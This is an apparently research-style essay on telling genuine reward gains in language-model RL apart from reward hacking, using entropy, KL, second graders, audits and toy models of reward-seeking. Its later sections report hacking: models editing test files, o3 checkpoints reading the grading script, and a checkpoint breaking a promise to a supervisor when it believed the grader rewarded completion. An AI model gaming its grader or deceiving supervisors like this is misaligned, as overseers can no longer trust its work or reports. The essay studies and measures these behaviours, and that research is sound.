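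The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) accepts that tracking length and formatting helps against known weaknesses, but considers chasing each such feature separately unsustainable. This tracking would miss an exploit that changes neither length nor formatting.

### Entropy, KL divergence and update direction

Ghosh and colleagues interpret entropy together with the KL divergence from the reference model. When KL rises, falling entropy means the policy is concentrating on fewer responses, while steady entropy suggests a broader shift, which they consider benign. They also worry less about an entropy drop if it comes after reward has levelled off.

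KL rose and entropy fell in all their runs, most strongly in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. KL and entropy together, like entropy alone, can't show whether a policy has narrowed onto correct answers or onto an exploit.

KL can also fail to reveal an exploit. According to the survey, a policy can exploit an easily produced feature, such as a flattering tone, with very little effect on overall KL. Suppose an exploit accounts for 1% of responses under the reference model and 5% under the trained policy, with relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence is 0.05·ln 5 + 0.95·ln(0.95/0.99), or about 0.04 nats per response. For a 500-token response, that is less than 0.0001 nats per token.

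Practitioners often set warning thresholds for these measures. Verma suggests intervening when average entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, and treating a KL of around 0.5 as too far from the reference model. The book reports that such signals often appeared 30 to 100 steps before reward visibly broke down. Verma calls the thresholds starting points and advises engineers to take their own measurements. The thresholds come from one practitioner's runs on one or a few GPUs, and normal entropy varies with the model and the clipping settings. Crossing a threshold is a reason to inspect the run, but it doesn't show what caused a gain.

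The weights may contain a more specific signal. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) subtract a model's initial weights from its current ones and find the direction that accounts for most of the change in each weight matrix. They compare this direction at steps 20 and 80. A similarity of 1 means training has kept changing the weights in the same direction.

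In a clean run, the average similarity was about 0.8 for nearly all types of weight matrix. In a run with reward hacking, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and it sometimes fell below 0.1 in the least consistent layers. The researchers also restricted updates to directions estimated from a short period of clean supervised training. Without this restriction, reward approached 0.9 through the loophole within about 50 steps, and true reward later fell to zero. With it, true reward was still above 0.50 after two passes through the data. This supports a link between update direction and exploitation, although the restriction may also work by keeping the model closer to the supervised examples.

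The researchers describe the work as preliminary. They used one 3-billion-parameter model and a planted loophole, which the model had already exploited heavily by step 80 of ordinary training. A legitimate change of method might also change the direction of the updates. To know how much drift is normal, an engineer would need a comparable clean run, which most projects don't have.

### A second grader on the same rollouts

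A stricter or more capable grader can rescore the run's existing rollouts without affecting training. If the extra reward comes from better work, both graders' scores should rise. If it comes from an exploit that only the training grader accepts, the second grader's score should stay flat or fall. EleutherAI used this comparison to set an upper bound on how much exploits could have contributed to reward.

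Reward and the share of fully correct programs can differ greatly even without deliberate gaming. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a policy rewarded for the share of tests passed earned partial credit without learning to solve the problems. Its reward levelled off after about 100 steps, while fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used two judges to date the start of exploitation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health questions. The training reward was one judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They used the first judge's score alone as the clean measure.

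They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which two smoothed signals both cross a threshold: the gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the rewarded feature. Hacking emerged in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, between steps 68 and 478. The clean score then levelled off or fell while the training reward kept climbing.

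The exact onset step can depend heavily on the thresholds. Across the 12 pairs of thresholds the researchers tried, the onset of one formatting feature ranged from step 301 to step 443. They could also measure the gap precisely because they had designed the exploit, but in an ordinary run the second grader may have the same weakness as the first. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model as judge, a model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, against 8.5 for one trained without a bonus, but on a strict instruction-following benchmark it scored 23.7 against 33.3.

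The early rollouts contained some warning of which features would become exploits. The researchers calculated how much more common each feature was in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones over the first 60 steps. Within each task, hacking began earlier when the feature was more closely associated with success. This pattern is promising but needs more testing, because there were only three hacking runs per task.

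Better formatting can widen the gap between two graders' scores without any increase in exploits. Suppose 3% of rollouts contain correct answers that only the second grader can parse, and better formatting cuts this to 0.5%. The training reward rises by 2.5 points while the second score stays the same, so the gap widens by 2.5 points. Engineers should therefore track both the share of rollouts that only the training grader accepts and the share that only the second grader accepts. A rise in the first share could come from exploits, while a fall in the second suggests better formatting.

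The first number still counts honest work that a strict grader wrongly rejects, as in Zhang's coding experiment, so someone has to inspect the disagreements. The second grader also needs to stay out of the reward because, according to the survey, using a diagnostic to guide training puts optimization pressure on the diagnostic too.

### Whether reward gains fall on exploits

A second grader can also show whether exploits are especially common among the responses whose reward improved. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a measure for this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones, given an image and a question. A 235-billion-parameter model that was not used in the training judged the results.

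The reward hacking rate is the share of all the trained model's responses that the judge classifies as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among responses that earned more reward than the starting model's response to the same input. Suppose 300 of 1,000 responses are hacks, and 400 of the 1,000 earned more reward than the starting model's, including 180 of the hacks. The hacking rate is 30% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 45%, so hacks are more common among the responses that gained reward than among all responses.

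One of Yao and colleagues' rewards mainly checked the response's structure and strongly favoured refusals. With that reward, the 2-billion-parameter model had a hacking rate of 42.6%, and the judge's average quality rating fell by 0.98 on a ten-point scale while reward rose. The newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the hacking rate in both the smallest and largest models, with this reward and with one that also compared answers with a reference. They conclude that training was actively creating failures.

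That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the measure doesn't account for whether the starting model's response was already a hack. A response counts as newly rewarded even if training only turned a low-scoring hack into a high-scoring one.

Pass/fail graders need a further adjustment, which is to compare the newly rewarded failure rate with the share of exploits among passing responses. Reward can improve only on a response that passes, and every exploit passes by definition, so exploits are automatically more common among improved responses than among all responses. If 10% of all responses are exploits and 50% pass, exploits make up 20% of passing responses. The newly rewarded failure rate would then also be 20%, even if exploits were no more common on prompts that used to fail.

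With that correction, the measure works well for late gains. An engineer can use the checkpoint at the held-out plateau as the starting model and compare it with a later checkpoint on the same prompts. If the newly rewarded failure rate is well above the share of exploits among accepted responses, exploits are concentrated where reward has grown.

Yao and colleagues also report a simpler comparison from a chart-reading task, where a reward for formatting alone grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold. This is a clear warning sign, but it doesn't show what share of the gain came from exploits, because multiples depend on the starting values, and an accuracy that starts at 60%, for example, can't grow 4.7-fold.

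Average quality can rise while some responses get worse. With the reward that compared answers with a reference, the 32-billion-parameter model improved on average, but the judge rated 26.4% of its responses worse than the starting model's. The study covers one model family, and its hacking rates come from a model's judgement rather than human labels.

### Reading a random sample of accepted rollouts

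Reading rollouts takes the most work of the main tests, but it is the only one that can reveal an exploit nobody anticipated. The sample should be random and drawn from all accepted rollouts. Choosing the longest or strangest ones may uncover exploits faster, but it can't show how common they are. Reviewers should see rollouts from the plateau and from later training in mixed order, without knowing which are which, so that their expectations don't affect the counts.

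A small sample can miss a rare exploit. If exploits make up 0.5% of accepted rollouts, a sample of 200 contains none about 37% of the time. Finding none in 200 only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1.5%. Reviewers can also miss subtle exploits and may disagree about whether an incomplete solution is an exploit or an honest mistake.

Automatic detectors could help reviewers decide where to look. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained classifiers on the internal activity of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers learned to separate models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking from models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. On models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two, their verdicts agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.95. (F1 combines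 the share of hacks that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right.)

These models learned to hack by imitation, so the results may not apply to exploits that emerge in reinforcement learning. Detectors also raise many false alarms when exploits are rare. If 2.5% of accepted rollouts are exploits, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only about a third of the rollouts it flags would be exploits. It could still help reviewers find examples, but counting its alarms would greatly overstate the exploit rate.

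### A worked log

The following log is hypothetical. Held-out accuracy has levelled off, and the engineer compares the checkpoint at the plateau with a later one.

| Measurement | At the plateau | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Rollouts cut off or impossible to parse | 4% | 1% |
| Exploits in 200 accepted rollouts | 1 | 5 |

Reward has risen by 6 points, and 3% of rollouts no longer fail because of truncation or parse errors. If 90% of those recovered answers are correct, they account for 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.027, or 2.7 points, of the gain.

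The audit covered only accepted rollouts, so the engineer multiplies each exploit rate by the mean reward to get exploits as a share of all rollouts. The share rises from 0.5% × 0.88 = 0.44% at the plateau to 2.5% × 0.94 = 2.35% later, so exploits add about 1.9 points. Subtracting both contributions from the 6-point gain leaves about 1.4 points for more consistent success.

On these estimates, benign channels account for about two-thirds of the gain and exploits for about one-third. But finding five exploits in a sample of 200 gives an exact 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 5.7% for the true exploit rate. The table shows how the split changes over that range if the other estimates stay the same.

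| Later exploit rate among accepted rollouts | Points from exploits | Points left for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 2.5% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5.7% | 4.9 | −1.6 |

Exploits hardly matter at the low end, but at the high end they supply most of the gain, and the negative remainder means that some of them have replaced correct answers. The plateau estimate is also uncertain because it depends on a single exploit. If the exploit rate had not changed, each of the six exploits would have been equally likely to appear in either sample, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The audit therefore doesn't establish that exploits increased.

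A larger audit would narrow the range. Fifty exploits in 2,000 accepted rollouts would put the later rate between about 1.9% and 3.3%, and the contribution from exploits between about 1.3 and 2.7 points if the plateau rate were known. Reviewers could avoid reading all 2,000 rollouts closely by examining every rollout that a second grader rejects and a random sample of those it accepts, then weighting the results by group size.

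The other estimates also need checking. If only half the recovered answers were correct, formatting and completion would add 1.5 points instead of 2.7, and the remainder would grow to 2.6. The remainder measures consistency only indirectly, because it also includes errors in the other two estimates, memorized answers, and ordinary mistakes that the grader accepts. If the remainder comes from consistency, per-prompt counts among rollouts that finished and parsed should show enough prompts moving from five, six or seven passes to eight to account for it.

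### Signals for each source

The table applies when the evaluation has a sound grader and gives the model enough tokens to finish. The entries are typical patterns, and several sources can contribute to the same gain.

| Source of the gain | Held-out accuracy | Second grader on the same rollouts | Passes per prompt | Other signals | Accepted rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More consistent success on practised problems | Flat | Rises with reward | From 5–7 of 8 to 8 of 8 | Entropy often falls | Sound solutions |
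| Memorized answers | Flat | Rises if it checks only answers | Can jump from 0 of 8 | Entropy may fall most on practised prompts | Right answers with unsupported reasoning |
| Better formatting | Flat with a tolerant parser | Flat if it could already read the answers | Small rises on many prompts | Parse failures fall | Same solutions, clearer answers |
| Finishing before the limit | Flat or lower | Rises with reward | Rises where responses were too long | Truncation falls | Complete, often shorter solutions |
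| Length or style that a learned grader favours | Flat | Flat or rises less | Not applicable to uncapped scores | For length, little gain within buckets | Padding, or useful detail |
| Exploits in place of failures | Flat | Flat while reward rises | Can jump from 0 of 8 | KL may barely change; update direction may drift | Task not done |
| Exploits in place of correct answers | Falls if the exploit carries over | Falls | Can stay at 8 of 8 | KL may barely change; update direction may drift | Task not done on problems the policy used to solve |
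| A new skill | Rises if it carries over | Rises with reward | Can jump from 0 of 8 | Entropy may rise briefly | Sound solutions by a new method |

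## Whether ordinary gains can still teach a model to seek reward

An audit that finds no exploits shows that the policy earned its reward by doing the task, but not what the policy was aiming at. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list. One policy handles empty lists because it reasons that the user may pass one, while another does so because it reasons that the hidden tests probably include one. Both write the same correct program and get full marks, and a rise in such programs would look like more consistent success on every log test described so far.

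An update also strengthens the reasoning behind a rewarded response, so ordinary gains could teach a model to seek reward if thinking about the grader helps it score. Such thinking plausibly does help with some ways of scoring higher that involve no exploit. For example, a policy that reasons about what the checker can read is more likely to put its answer in the box.

### A toy model of two kinds of reasoning

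*Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, puts this idea into equations. It assumes that every rollout either reasons about reward or doesn't. Let p be the share of rollouts that do, and let s_R be their average reward, which the post calls the reward-seeking skill. The other rollouts earn s_L on average. The post calls this the local skill, because it consists of habits that work in one training environment and may not carry over to others. Expected reward is then

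J = p·s_R + (1 − p)·s_L

The post controls p through a single adjustable number z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z is the log-odds that a rollout reasons about reward. If training follows the gradient of expected reward, z changes at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)·(s_R − s_L)

Reward-seeking becomes more common if its skill is higher than the alternative's, and less common if its skill is lower. It spreads slowly while rare because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

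The two skills also improve during training, each faster the more rollouts practise it. Each has its own learnability, a constant that sets how quickly it improves with practice. Reward-seeking can therefore win in a single environment either by starting with a higher skill that the local habits don't match in time, or by starting at the same level and improving faster.

When a model trains in many environments, an update in one also affects the others. Suppose each update towards reasoning about reward has a tenth of its effect in every other environment, and local skills don't transfer at all. With 100 environments, the push towards reward-seeking is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as strong as with one, while each local skill improves no faster than before. The post predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start,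 the more environments it needed to win, and the relationship was roughly linear on logarithmic axes.

None of this requires an exploit. In the model, reward-seeking can win even on tasks where only correct answers score.

### What mastery does to the selection

Selection between the two kinds of reasoning depends on the difference in their skills, and mastery shrinks that difference. The table shows the rate of change of z, omitting the learning rate, when 10% of rollouts reason about reward.

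| Situation | Reward-seeking skill | Local skill | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.018 |
| Near mastery | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0009 |
| Exploitable grader, local skill at its limit | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.018 |

Selection for reward-seeking is 20 times weaker near mastery than early in training, so the share of rollouts that seek reward barely changes after that point. If 40% of rollouts reason about reward when both skills approach 1, about 40% will continue to. On this account, ordinary gains teach reward-seeking mostly while the policy is still learning the task.

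The small difference that remains near mastery can also change sign. With equal learnabilities and the numbers in the middle row, the local skill improves about 35 times as fast as the reward-seeking skill, because nine times as many rollouts use it and there is more of it left to learn. The local skill would soon overtake the reward-seeking skill, and training would then select weakly against reward-seeking.

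In the last row, the policy can solve the tasks honestly only 80% of the time, but reward-seeking rollouts can always satisfy the grader. The difference in reward never closes, so selection stays as strong as it was early on. The slowdown therefore depends on a grader that gives no extra reward for reward-seeking.

GRPO weakens the slowdown because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward. In very large groups, this would reduce the 20-fold drop between the first two rows to about sixfold. In groups of eight, the drop is still about 15-fold, because all eight rollouts pass in 86% of groups near mastery and those groups exert no pressure.

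*Physics of RL* warns against taking the details seriously and acknowledges several unrealistic assumptions:

- Every rollout belongs wholly to one kind, and a single number describes the tendency to reason about reward.
- Both skills can reach the same maximum, so neither kind of reasoning has a lasting advantage.
- Getting better at the task without thinking about reward doesn't help the rollouts that do think about it. The post suggests that a better model would let local skill help them, which would make reward-seeking more likely to win.
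- Effects from different environments simply add up.
- The policy trains on all environments at once, with no progression from easy to hard.

A commenter also pointed out that the model does not account for the difficulty of learning a skill. If reward-seeking works only by using local skill, the policy may gain more by improving that skill directly. Another difficulty is that skills such as arithmetic also transfer between tasks, so wide transfer favours all general skills, including those developers want.

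### When both motives score equally

Training can reinforce one motive more than another even when both earn the same reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers three patterns of thought: an ineffective one that usually fails, an aligned one, and a misaligned one that succeeds just as often as the aligned one in training but fails elsewhere. Because the grader scores only the outcome, the two successful patterns always have the same advantage, but the one the policy samples more often is also reinforced more often. Geodesic proves that, in the idealized continuous version of this model, the ratio of the more common pattern to the rarer one always grows.

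For example, suppose the policy starts with 20% reward-seeking rollouts that always succeed, 10% intent-following rollouts that also always succeed, and 70% that always fail. Under Geodesic's equations, the ratio of reward-seeking to intent-following rollouts grows from 2:1 to about 14:1 by the time the success rate reaches 99%. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the ratio to about 43:1, but takes roughly seven times as much training as reaching 99% did. If the reward-seeking and intent-following shares were swapped, training would entrench intent-following just as strongly.

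The success curve would be identical in both cases. In Geodesic's simulations, too, runs that began with different mixtures of motives had indistinguishable results in training and diverged only on unfamiliar tasks. When the policy learned from a limited number of samples, even a run that began with evenly balanced motives could come to favor either one by chance.

Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove that language models behave like this. The toy models show how an entirely legitimate improvement could strengthen an unintended motive, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does in practice.

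### How to measure reward-seeking without reading motives

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers reasoned that a model that follows its grader should change its behaviour when those beliefs change, while a model that follows its users or developers should not.

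Putting the new belief in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because capable models may disbelieve it or recognize a test. In one example, a model saw that a stated grader preference conflicted with the user's and concluded that the real graders would reward siding with the user. The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that all treat a false claim as true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on that information, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

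A single false belief still leaves an ambiguity. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured one style and decided that the leadership must agree. To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues set two authorities against each other. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers style f and, say, users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The grader gap is

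gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed neither the grader nor users would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users over the grader would have a negative gap. To compare checkpoints, the researchers convert each rate r to log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), before subtracting, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

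The experiment used three style choices with no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and catching errors or letting them stop the program. Besides the grader, the authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation that served as a control. Each copy of the model trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each of two authorities.

### How the gap grew during an o3 run

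The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of authority pair, style and direction. They then measured the style of the code each copy wrote in 14 sets of tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against each of the three opposing authorities, with an estimated probability of an increase of 1.000 in every case. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less, though the estimated probability of a shift towards users over the European regulation was still 0.98. So the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more obedient to any authority in the documents.

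The increase was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence for any increase on longer programming exercises was weak. On a set that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

Later checkpoints mentioned the invented facts more often in their reasoning, which could have widened the gap without any change in motive. Højmark and colleagues therefore counted only responses that recalled the facts correctly, and the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each grader pairing. However, this check relies on few responses. It kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's responses on each of the ten sets of tasks that placed coding in an alignment-related scenario. The gap also grew among responses of similar length and when the researchers used raw rates instead of log-odds.

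The probabilities of 1.000 account for chance in which responses were sampled, but not for differences between fine-tuning runs, since each setting had only one run. The researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the final rates varied only between 82% and 86%. However, the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so independent sets might vary more. All the evidence of growth also comes from a single reinforcement learning run.

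### Honesty when the grader rewards something else

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. After promising a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, the model faced a coding task that it could finish only with that tool.

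| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more dishonest than the earlier one under one belief and more honest under the other. A developer whose evaluation appeared to reward honesty would have seen honesty improve during training. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

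The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion didn't make it more deceptive. Most of the gap came from the opposite belief, which made it keep its promise. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. The documents also described situations much like the test, which probably made the beliefs easier to apply there than elsewhere.

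### Checking the measure on known cases

To test their measure of motives on cases where the answer was known, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and note that the original model already favoured the grader.

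For a more independent check, Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks until they passed by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap for list comprehensions on short Python problems and averaged it over the three opposing authorities. After the reward-hacking training, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward hacking more strongly.

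The invented documents never mentioned editing tests. A narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why a model also switched to the coding style the grader favoured, so the training had apparently taught something broader. But because these models had learned from exploits, their larger gaps support the claim that exploitation can teach reward-seeking and don't show whether correct answers can too.

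The o3 results don't settle that question either, because the study doesn't link the growth of the gap to tasks the model had already mastered or to any particular source of reward gain. The gap may have grown mainly while the model was still acquiring skills, as the toy model would predict, or late in the run through exploits. Exploitation is plausible because some checkpoints from the run often searched for the grading script and read it. Separating these explanations would require two runs on the same tasks, one with the loopholes closed, and measuring the gap in each when held-out performance plateaus and again after further training.

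### What reward hacking shows about motives

A policy can exploit its grader out of habit, without seeking reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a reward-seeker can also behave well without hacking. Counting exploits is therefore a poor way to measure reward-seeking, because it can give both false positives and false negatives.

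Sceptics go further and argue that the reward hacking seen so far gives little reason to think that models pursue reward at all. Developers mostly see unintended solutions, such as hard-coded outputs. A system that wanted reward for its own sake would take more interest in the reward signal, for instance by trying to overwrite its score or searching for the input its reward model rates most highly. On this view, reward shapes a model during training, but nothing guarantees that the finished model wants it. The model might want to finish tasks or look competent, or it might only have habits. Even a model that writes "this should get a higher score" may be describing its plan rather than its goal.

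Højmark and colleagues accept part of this argument. They don't count a policy as reward-seeking just because it earns a lot of reward. For example, they exclude a game-playing agent that kept circling to collect points instead of finishing a boat race, because it had no representation of a grader. They also agree that written reasoning is an unreliable guide. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%, so they sometimes did so without mentioning it.

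They reply to the rest that a model can be dangerous without wanting reward for its own sake. Their definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval and one that uses approval to protect some other goal, because both do what they think the grader rewards while the grader is watching. A model that only wants to "solve the task" comes close to meeting the definition if training has taught it that the task is whatever the tests check. When the late o3 checkpoint believed that the grader valued completion, it broke its promise to a supervisor in most attempts, and which of these motives was responsible makes little practical difference to the supervisor.

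The sceptics can still question what the grader gap measures. A model might use the grader's preferences only as the best evidence of what the task requires, with no further interest in its score. The contrast with users and leadership makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it, and the researchers acknowledge that an authority they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, might matter more to the model than the grader does. If no grader were present, a model that had used the grader's preferences to understand the task would still try to do good work, while a model that worked only for approval would have no reason to.
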